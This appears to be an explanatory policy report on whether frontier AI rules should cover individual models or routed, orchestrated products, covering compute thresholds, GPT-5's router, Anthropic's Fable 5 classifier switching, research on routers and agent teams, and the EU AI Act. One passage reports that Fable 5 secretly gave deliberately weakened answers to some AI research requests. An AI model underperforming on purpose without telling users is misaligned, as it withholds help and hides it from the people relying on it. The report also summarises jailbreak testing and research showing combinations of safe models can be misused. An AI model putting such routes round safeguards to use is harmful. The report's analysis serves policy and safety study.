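# Should frontier AI regulation attach to individual models or to deployed routing systems?

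## Models, routers and the products built from them

Frontier AI regulation places special duties on the companies behind the most capable general-purpose AI, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The European Union, California and New York are among the governments that have passed such laws. Most of these laws single out individual models, usually by the amount of computation used to train them. But when a person asks ChatGPT or Claude a question, any of several models may answer, and software the person never sees often chooses which one. Lawmakers therefore must decide whether to regulate the individual model or the whole product that draws on several.

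### Models and training compute

A model is a trained set of numerical weights that turns an input into an output. In a large language model, the input is text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a prediction of the next token. The model writes an answer by predicting one token after another. A leading model has hundreds of billions of weights (also called parameters) or more, and a developer can copy them like any other file.

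Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, or by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the product, describes how reinforcement learning trains the company's "reasoning" models to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an older one, and the new model can gain much of the older one's ability with a fraction of the computation.

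Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer used to train a model. A rule of thumb gives a fair estimate for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26.

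Outsiders often don't know the number of parameters or training tokens, so they estimate the computation from the hardware. For example, 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, running for 65 days at 40% of their top speed, would perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the same total as before. Both methods are inexact. The rule of thumb fits pretraining best and misses the computation used to generate practice answers during reinforcement learning, while the hardware method depends on a guess about how busy the chips were.

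Running a trained model takes inference compute, about two operations per parameter for each token. The 400-billion-parameter model would use 8 × 10^14 operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens, and fifty times that if it first wrote 49,000 tokens of reasoning. A company can make a product much more capable by using more inference compute, but this does not add to the model's training compute and so does not count towards a threshold based only on training.

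### How a router works

A router decides which of several models answers a request. A classifier (a small model that sorts inputs into types) or a learned scorer takes the request and any earlier conversation and estimates how well each candidate model would handle it. A rule then chooses a model based on these estimates, and only that candidate runs to write the answer.

One simple rule is to choose the model with the highest value of q − λc, where q is the predicted quality of its answer, c is the cost of producing it and λ is the weight the operator gives to cost. Suppose a large model costs 10 units per request, a small one costs 1, and λ is 0.01. For an easy question, the scorer predicts a quality of 0.95 for the large model and 0.90 for the small one. Subtracting λc leaves 0.85 and 0.89, so the small model answers. For a hard question, predictions of 0.90 and 0.50 leave 0.80 and 0.49,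 so the large model answers. If the operator runs short of chips and raises λ to 0.05, the small model gets the hard question too, by 0.45 to 0.40, and the product becomes weaker on hard questions even though nobody has retrained a model.

Router designs differ mostly in how they estimate quality. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts the methods into six families, including routers that estimate how difficult a question is and routers that measure how uncertain a model is about its answer. RouteLLM, which *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) reviews, uses records of which answers people preferred to learn which questions to send to a strong model and which to a weak one.

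In a cascade, a model, usually a cheap one, answers first and a scorer grades the answer. If the score is poor, the request goes to the next model. FrugalGPT, a well-known example, learns both the order of the models and the scorers. *RLCascadeRouter* explains that a single-step router can choose from a broad pool but cannot switch models after seeing the answer, while an ordinary cascade can try another model but only in a fixed order. The paper's own system can stop or call any untried model at every step. Cascades also cost more per question than they may seem to, since one request can trigger several model calls. *SWRouter* (2026), a paper on routing long conversations, gives this as a reason to choose one model at the outset.

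Orchestration combines the work of several models, or several copies of one model, on the same task. The simplest form is a vote, in which the operator asks a model the same question, say, twenty times and returns the most common answer. More elaborate forms split the task into parts. A good combination can perform better than any model in it.

The word "router" has another meaning, which causes confusion in legal discussion. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain many parallel blocks of weights ("experts") and a small internal router sends each token to a few of them. The developer trains the experts and this router together as one network, and an expert cannot answer a question on its own. A mixture-of-experts model is therefore one model with one figure for training compute. The rule of thumb for estimating that figure uses only the active parameters,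 so a model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token and was trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The routers in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* instead form a separate layer that selects among independently trained models. A product built this way has a training-compute figure for each model but no obvious figure for the whole.

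### GPT-5: a developer routing among its own models

GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, consisted of a fast model (gpt-5-main), a slower reasoning model (gpt-5-thinking), a mini version of each, and a router that chose among them. According to OpenAI, the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's stated wishes, so writing "think hard about this" could bring in the reasoning model. Once a user reached a usage limit, the mini versions took over. OpenAI kept training the router on live signals, including when users switched models by hand, so the mix of models answering users could shift from week to week even if the models themselves stayed the same. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI did not disclose the router's architecture.

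OpenAI applied its own safety rules to one component of what the public knew as a single product, GPT-5. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on severe risks, it treated the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards. It did so as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

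The router had a large effect on which models people used. Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the share of free users using reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of paying Plus users from 7% to 24% (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*). But reasoning models are slow and expensive. OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models on its free and cheapest paid plans, according to a release note of 11 December 2025 quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reports a source's claim that the long waits had reduced the number of daily users. OpenAI said it made the change because these users preferred the standard chat.

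The change came more slowly for subscribers on higher plans. In March 2026 OpenAI moved automatic switching into a settings menu. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reports that many users had found the router opaque and suspected the company of steering costly requests to cheaper models. OpenAI's mid-year help page, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, still described the product as "a single auto-switching system". On 6 August, OpenAI announced that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would give Plus and Pro subscribers both instant answers and deeper reasoning. The company had said at GPT-5's launch that it planned to merge the two abilities into one model.

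In December 2026, ChatGPT still has many models, but users do most of the choosing. According to OpenAI's current page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, subscribers pick a model and then a thinking level. GPT-6 Sol serves the levels from Instant to Extra High, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, serves the Pro level. Some switching is still automatic. ChatGPT moves subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 at medium effort when they use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance, and Business customers have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking by itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) also list two small fallback models, from March and April, that were not in the menu and that subscribers could reach only by hitting a limit.

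### Routing among other companies' models

A company can run a router without having trained any of the models it routes to. It buys access to several developers' models through their APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another), adds a router and sells the result under its own name. OpenRouter, which resells access to many developers' models, has offered an automatic routing option. The EU calls such a firm a downstream provider, meaning a company that builds an AI system on a model, whether its own or someone else's.

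A firm that routes queries among other developers' models can measure their prices, speed and answers to test questions, which is all a learned scorer needs. It can also add or drop a model overnight. But it usually cannot inspect the weights, and it cannot work out a model's training compute if the developer keeps the training figures secret. If the firm were legally required to report the compute behind its product, it would have to ask the developers for the figures.

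Customers can also control part of the routing inside a developer's own product. OpenAI has let administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces send the automatic router's reasoning requests to a smaller model, "Thinking mini". Two firms with the same subscription could then get answers to the same question from different models.

### Claude Fable 5: routing as a safeguard

Routing can also keep a powerful model away from certain requests. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had made generally available. Separate AI classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to distil the model. When they detect one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. In early data, this switch occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

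On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. In tests of hacking ability, Anthropic found that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, while it described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. In those tests, the classifiers blocked flagged requests outright instead of passing them to Opus, and no one tried to get round them. A separate outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across the board) in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. The public product and the one for vetted specialists therefore differed in the software around the weights, and that difference depended on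 the software resisting attempts to get round it.

Anthropic has kept the pairing through version 5.2. Its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 calls Fable and Mythos "two configurations" of one model, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again presents them as the same underlying model.

Switching has become more elaborate since the launch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page from the autumn, explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user's message is harmless. Biology requests may go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation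 instead.

For software developers who use Fable through the API, by contrast, a blocked request stops unless they have set up a fallback, which Anthropic lets them run either on its servers or in their own code. The same model can therefore be part of a routed product for one customer and stand alone for another, with the classifiers running in both cases.

One of the original restrictions involved no routing. Fortune (2026) reported that for some requests connected with AI research and development, Fable 5 itself gave a deliberately weakened answer without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what people ask or notify them that it won't. By the autumn, Anthropic listed a narrow set of such tasks among the subjects that lead to a visible switch.

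OpenAI has also used routing for safety. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test in which messages on sensitive and emotional topics could go to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. According to the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the switch was temporary and worked message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. When OpenAI removed the router for free users that December, they also lost this protection. The Decoder reports that OpenAI justified this by saying the new default model scored better on safety benchmarks. By October 2026 a version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* told Plus and Pro subscribers that the service could still switch models for safety.

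### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking a step such as running code or searching the web, then using the result to choose the next step. A team of agents is a form of orchestration. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT has been able to run several agents in parallel on different parts of a task since 16 October 2026, and that the user can open each finished part to see what the agent did.

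A team of ten copies of one model uses ten times the inference compute of a single copy, but the training compute is the same, so a training-compute threshold does not distinguish between them.

Safety tests can miss the difference too. At GPT-5's launch, OpenAI also offered gpt-5-thinking-pro, which was gpt-5-thinking with extra parallel computation on each question. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations in that setting because it judged the results for the ordinary setting to be "strong proxies". That assumption seems fair for tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but it is harder to accept for tests of dangerous ability, since the extra computation is meant to improve answers to hard questions.

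### Model, deployed system or developer

A law can attach duties to the model, to the deployed system (everything a user's request passes through, including the router, models, filters and interface) or to the developer as a company. The choice may matter little for a chatbot that runs on one model from the company that trained it, because the same company carries the duties in each case. But it can determine whether anyone has a duty at all for a routed product.

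A rule about models would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one model, and testing the weights alone would give the same result for both. A rule about deployed systems would treat them as two products with very different risks, and a regulator might reasonably require less of Fable. A rule about developers would apply to Anthropic whichever of the two it sold.

When a router draws on other companies' models, a rule about models puts the duties on the companies that trained them, and nobody is responsible for the combination. A rule about deployed systems puts the duties on the router's operator, who may know little about how the models were developed. A rule that applies only to large developers could exclude the operator entirely, even if its product uses the strongest models on the market.

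How much that gap matters depends on whether models can do dangerous things in combination that none of them can do alone. If they cannot, regulating each model separately loses little.

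## What a combination of models can do that its parts cannot

A product that only routes requests between models can score higher than its best model, because different models succeed at different tasks. But it cannot solve a task that all of its models fail. Products that have several models work together, or that give one model tools and extra time, don't have this limit. But in controlled tests, many of them do no better than a single model, and some do much worse.

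### The limit on routing

A pure router passes each request to one model and returns that model's answer unchanged. If no model in the pool can solve a task, the router cannot solve it either.

Suppose that on a test of 100 tasks, model A solves 60, model B solves 55, and 40 are solved by both. That leaves 20 tasks that only A solves, 15 that only B solves and 25 that neither solves. A perfect router therefore solves 40 + 20 + 15 = 75. The choice of model matters only on the 35 tasks that exactly one model solves. A router that chooses correctly on 80% of these solves 28 of them, for a total of 40 + 28 = 68.

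The product's eight-point lead over A depends on a good router. Sending every task to A would win 20 of the 35 disputed tasks, or 57%, and only match A's score. Choosing between the models at random would win 17.5 on average and lower the product's score to 57.5, which is less than A scores alone.

For any number of models and N tasks, let Y(i, m) equal 1 if model m solves task i and 0 if it does not. The limit is then:

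highest possible score = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₘ Y(i, m)

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and calls a router that reaches the limit an oracle, because it would have to know which answers were right before choosing. A real router has access only to the request. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) proves that the best possible router of this kind can do no better than the oracle and will usually do worse. The request may not contain the information that matters, such as whether one model will make a mistake halfway through a calculation.

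An oracle's score can overstate what routing could achieve, because models answer with some randomness. If two copies of the same model each solve a certain kind of task half the time, at least one will succeed on 75% of the tasks in a single run each. The oracle then looks 25 percentage points better than either copy, although a router gains nothing by choosing between them. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, found a similar effect with five training runs of one seven-billion-parameter model, where chance could account for 0.096 of an apparent gap of 0.113. Chance matters less when the models themselves differ. When Lu and colleagues sampled each answer ten times from a pool of nine models and counted the majority result, about 93% of the gap between the best router and the oracle remained.

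The limit applies to each task as well as to the average. A product that routes between a strong coding model and a strong biology model may beat both on a mixed exam, but its chance of completing a particular biology task is no higher than the biology model's. A regulator worried about a single dangerous ability could therefore find the most a pure router could do by testing each model separately, provided the tests gave each model the same tools and effort as the product does.

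### How close real routers come

FrugalGPT (2023) and RouteLLM (2024) were designed mainly to save money. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested both alongside newer methods on ten sets of questions. The pool had 13 large models, but FrugalGPT and RouteLLM chose only between GPT-5, the most accurate on average, and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B. The best routers were at most 4% more accurate than GPT-5 alone, or matched its accuracy for 31.7% less money. FrugalGPT struggled to save money without losing accuracy.

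OpenRouter's automatic option, a commercial router, scored 24.7% below GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was one of the models it could choose. A company may accept a lower score to reduce the price, so this doesn't prove that the router failed at its own job. But it does show that the strongest model in a pool can be a bad guide to how the product performs for an ordinary user.

Lu and colleagues also found small gaps between the top methods when they ran 21 routing methods on five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). On one benchmark, the best 15 methods were within 0.23 percentage points of each other. The best result on each benchmark was still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle's. A simple method that looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them ranked in the top two on every benchmark.

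Their explanation is that routers learn which model is generally better rather than which will get a particular question right. In their nine-model benchmark, about 65% of the shortfall came from 14% of the questions, each of which at most three models could answer. Using about 300,000 labelled questions, larger text encoders and fine-tuning improved eight router designs by an average of only 1.24 points.

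Shihab and colleagues got a similar result with eight small models of up to seven billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the best model scored 60.7%. At least one of the eight was right on 91.3% of the questions, but the best router improved on the best model by only 2.3 points. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the gap between 60.7% and 91.3%, since if all eight models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 90% of the time.

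With larger models, even a perfect router would add only a few points on most tests. In *The Capability Frontier* (2026), Fowler, Smith and colleagues ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks. The best single model for each benchmark averaged 82.4%, and a perfect router would have averaged 88.8% after a correction for luck. The difference was greater on some of the harder tests, such as the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, where the score rose from 35.8% to 49.1%. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a routing company that would benefit from a high figure for routing. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a similar difference in a separate test of three newer models on 615 business questions. The best model scored 88.4%, and choosing the best answer to each question would have scored 92.8%.

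Real routers achieve only part of the gain that an oracle would get by always picking the best model for each query, so a product that only routes queries is unlikely to be much more capable than its best model. A law that covers that model therefore misses little of the product's raw ability.

### How combined work gets past the limit

The limit on routing depends on one model doing the whole task and the product returning its first answer. An orchestrated product doesn't have to meet either condition.

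Suppose model A can do only the first part of a two-part task, and model B only the second. A router that sends the whole task to one model will fail whichever model it chooses, but a product that gives each model the part it can do will succeed.

Running a single model repeatedly can help too. If a model solves a task in 10% of its attempts, and the product can recognise a correct solution, then twenty independent attempts produce at least one solution 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). Computer-checkable proofs and programming tasks with good automatic tests come close to this case. Where no check exists, the product can take a vote. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 60% of the time, the majority of 21 independent answers is right about 83% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers accuracy to about 17%.

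Fowler and colleagues estimate that perfect routing would cut the error rate by an average of 54% compared with the best model for each benchmark. Choosing among several finished answers from the models would cut it by 82% if the judge made no mistakes and cost nothing. No real judge meets those conditions, so the 82% figure is an upper bound.

Tools can extend what a model can do without changing its weights. A model that often makes mistakes multiplying two twenty-digit numbers can write a short program that multiplies them correctly, and a model that has never seen a document can search for it.

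Variety among models may not be the main source of these gains. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) arranged open models in layers, each working from the previous layer's answers. The combination beat GPT-4o, then a leading model, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. But *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining several answers from one strong model often beat a mixture of different models, particularly when some models in the mixture were weaker.

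Combining different models seems to help when they are about equally good but make different mistakes. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points on the paper's scoring scale over the better of the two. Adding a fine-tuned open model whose outputs were less similar to theirs gained about 2.7 points. The leading models are apparently so alike that a product combining several companies' best models gains less than one might expect.

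There is also a theoretical reason why a scaffold can matter. A scaffold is the software around a model that splits up its task, gives it tools, and makes it check or retry its work. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train a single model to do alone what a model of the same size did inside a scaffold. The single models did worse, but larger ones, or ones that could reason for longer, narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves that a scaffold can carry out some searches that a model limited to a short chain of reasoning cannot, assuming that NL ⊄ TC⁰. This assumption from complexity theory means, roughly, that a circuit of fixed depth cannot solve every problem of finding a path through a network.

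### Controlled tests of teams of agents

Teams of agents usually use far more computation than a single agent, so a fair test has to separate the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of extra computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) did this by giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while it reasons. The questions required chaining several facts together. At every budget except the smallest, which left almost no room for reasoning, the single agent came first or statistically tied for first.

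Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write to each other on the basis of C. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* is the amount of information one thing carries about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so an agent that works from messages starts at a disadvantage.

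The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of all the information it is given. Real models lose track of long or cluttered material, and Tran and Kiela accept that a well-organised team could then do better. The inequality also doesn't account for how much a model can compute in a given number of steps, or whether an agent can fetch new information with a tool. The argument is a good reason to doubt that splitting up a problem helps by itself, but it does not prove that teams cannot outperform their members.

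Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, looked at tasks that require many steps and the use of tools. They compared a single agent with four team designs across 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with the same tools and prompts and a matched total number of steps. On average the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the average hides enormous variation. For five of the six benchmarks, the success rates were:

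| Benchmark | Kind of work | One agent | Best team design | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

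On the sixth, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, results ranged from a 1.7% gain with one design to a 19.2% loss with another. The worst result overall was a 70% loss on PlanCraft, from a team whose members did not communicate.

The difference between finance and Minecraft comes from the structure of the work. In finance, one agent can read a company's regulatory filings while another reads the news, and an orchestrator can then combine what they find. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a short sequence of steps, each of which depends on the last. The teams invented subtasks there, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up their budget on messages.

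Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. If that rule holds, teams are most useful on work single models still mostly fail, which is also where safety testers look for new dangerous abilities. The evidence is weak, though. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the statistical effect behind the rule disappears under a stricter correction, and that Kim and colleagues present it as a practical guide, not a law.

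Yang and Shi then tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, following a plan they had registered in advance. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an agent that advised on company policy, all built from the same model. On average, the team scored 28 points lower than a single agent. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the spending cap, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

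These losses partly reflect a flawed team. The orchestrator planned without seeing the tool descriptions, and when the database agent was told to change records, it did exactly as instructed only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi had built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. The results also depended on the simulated customer. In one case, a different customer turned a tie into a ten-point gain for the team. The study is good evidence that a plausible team can be much worse than its members, but it does not show that every team would be.

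Training the orchestrator seems to make a large difference to how well a combination performs. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) combined three models with eight billion parameters each. On HumanEval, a programming test, the combination scored 67.0% after one round of training and 88.4% after five, while its best member scored 72.4%. On MMLU, its score rose from 61.1% to 82.7%, while the best member scored 78.2%.

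*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) reports that a trained orchestrator beat both the best single agent and a system that ran all the agents in parallel, while a strong general-purpose model did considerably worse as the orchestrator. The trained orchestrator also beat two rival trained systems while making fewer calls to other models. Results for teams without a trained orchestrator may therefore understate what a company could achieve by training one.

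Some companies already sell such combinations. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* describes a product that draws on a pool of other companies' models, and claims that it performs at frontier level. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs* reports that the product matches Anthropic's Fable and Mythos on benchmarks. It also reports results from Sakana's own tests of research, mechanical design and financial forecasting.

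Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the limit on routing applies to Fugu. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a version in which the orchestrator scores each available model and passes the query to one of them, which is routing. The launch page also describes a model that can call several others, including further copies of itself, to work through a complex task. This is orchestration, and tests of the individual models would not reveal what the combined system could do. A rule that treated routing and orchestration alike would ignore the main technical difference between them.

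### What scaffolding and inference compute add

Much of the benefit of orchestration comes from using more computation while answering. A rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) converts this into the currency that compute thresholds use:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ten times more inference compute (one order of magnitude) would therefore be worth about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining (10^0.7 ≈ 5), and a hundred times more about as much as a 25-fold increase. The paper warns that such formulas can mislead because the benefit depends on the task.

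*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports a similar trade-off between training and inference compute, but with a limit. Using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute lets a developer get the same performance with about 100 times less training compute, after which the gains usually level off. Mathematics and coding are exceptions, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. These figures come from a 2023 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that predates today's reasoning models, so they are better used as a rough guide to the size of the effect than for calculation.

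Recent measurements also show that spending more helps, but the returns can fall quickly. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how efficiently AI systems use computation when they run research experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 did better at each higher level of reasoning effort. A scaffold that made it think still more improved its efficiency by a factor of 1.38 and cost 53% more, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may have had no effect or made efficiency slightly worse. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run.

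Scaffolds can help weak models much more than strong ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models studied a set of problems about what other people believe and intend, then wrote scaffolds for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Its score rose in all 72 runs, by 0.275 on average. Stronger models gained less because they made fewer mistakes for the scaffold to correct, and a poorly designed scaffold could make them get questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. The strong model does its reasoning once, when it writes the scaffold, and the small model benefits on every later question. Neither the small model's training compute nor its inference compute would fully account for the result.

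Researchers often cannot tell whether a scaffold helps because of its design or because it makes the model run longer. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared several scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles, and found that those with higher scores also cost more to run. The higher cost could be a result of the higher scores rather than their cause, because an agent that reaches more levels has more to play. Whether the gain comes from the design or the longer run may not matter much to a regulator, since users get the extra ability either way and a test of the bare model with a small budget would miss it.

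### Testing the models and testing the product

For a pure router, tests of each model show the upper limit of what the product can do, but not how often the product refuses harmful requests, because that depends on where the router sends them. Suppose a large model refuses 99% of harmful requests and a small one refuses 90%. If the router sends 80% of those requests to the small model, the product refuses 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 99% = 91.8%. If a user can steer the router towards the small model, the figure falls to 90%. Two companies could therefore build products with different levels of safety from the same pair of models.

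A combination can also be dangerous even when each of its models seems safe. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people could accomplish some harmful tasks far more often by using a capable model with strong safeguards together with a weaker, less guarded one than by using either alone. The capable model did not have to break its rules or produce anything harmful. The success rate tended to rise as either model improved, so the researchers expected the problem to grow. They concluded that developers should test models in combination and keep doing so after release, since a new model from any company could create a new risk.

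The study has weaknesses. It used models from 2024 and earlier, and for some tasks one language model wrote the test problems and another graded the results. The differences were still too large for small grading errors to explain. But in these experiments a person combined models from different developers, and no company sold the combination as a product. Tests of a deployed system would miss this kind of misuse, as would tests of a single model, unless the testers assumed that an attacker could also use other models.

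OpenAI's system cards have mostly reported on component models. The original GPT-5 card labeled each of the product's models separately for testing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on users in emotional distress, compared two versions of the default model, GPT-5 Instant. The GPT-5.1 addendum explained that an automatic mode would continue to choose between the Instant and Thinking models, and gave baseline safety results for the new model versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers one reasoning model, although it also describes protections against cyber misuse that apply in ChatGPT and the API.

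Anthropic's tests of Fable 5's hacking ability came closer to testing a product because they included the classifiers. They did not include the switch to a weaker model that many customers get.

A full product test would send the same questions through the router, tools and filters that customers use, and record which model answered. Testers would also need to repeat it more often than a model test, because an operator can retrain the router, as OpenAI did with GPT-5's, which can change where harmful requests go.

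## The EU AI Act: separate rules for models and for systems

The EU AI Act applies its rules for models to every general-purpose model behind a router, and its rules for AI systems to the product as a whole. The rules for models become much stricter above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The rules for systems depend mainly on what people use a product for, not on how capable it is. The Act does not add up the training compute of a product's component models. A company can therefore sell a general chatbot that combines several smaller models, and no one has a duty to test the chatbot for severe risks.

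The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) traces the split to the timing of ChatGPT's release. Lawmakers had built the Act around AI systems and the contexts in which people use them. When large general-purpose models became prominent during the negotiations, they added a parallel set of rules for models and used training compute to decide which ones to cover.

### How the Act defines models and systems

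Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. A GPAI model shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. A GPAI system is an AI system that is based on a GPAI model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or inside another system.

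A downstream provider can build on its own model, so OpenAI is both the provider of the models in ChatGPT and a downstream provider.

Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, distinguishes models from systems. A model is an essential part of an AI system, but it needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one, though a chat window is enough.

The Act does not mention routers. It also has no general definition of an AI model, which is a common problem. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, and many were unclear about where a model ends. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system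 as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

Under that definition, a product's router is part of the system, although a learned router has trained parameters and so is also a small model. The router inside a mixture-of-experts model, however, is part of that model.

### Duties on models and duties on systems

The Act divides models and systems into classes with very different duties. The dates for high-risk systems come from the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which includes the changes lawmakers made in summer 2026.

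| Class | What falls into it | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI model | Models with broad abilities, usually above 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content (Art. 53); an EU representative if the provider is outside the EU (Art. 54) | August 2025 |
| GPAI model with systemic risk | Models as capable as the most advanced ones, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, and models the Commission designates | The same, plus notification (Art. 52), model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity (Art. 55) | August 2025 |
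| Prohibited practice | Uses such as social scoring and harmful manipulation | A ban (Art. 5) | February 2025 |
| High-risk system | Listed uses in fields such as employment and border control; AI in certain regulated products | Risk management, logs, human oversight, a conformity assessment | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products |
| Transparency-risk system | Chatbots and systems that generate content | Telling people that they are dealing with AI and making AI content detectable (Art. 50) | August 2026 |
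| Other systems | Everything else | No specific duties | – |

Only Article 55 requires anyone to look for the severe risks that frontier regulation mainly targets. It applies to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Proving this for each model would be slow, so Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The notice can be due before training ends, since companies plan their computing budgets in advance.

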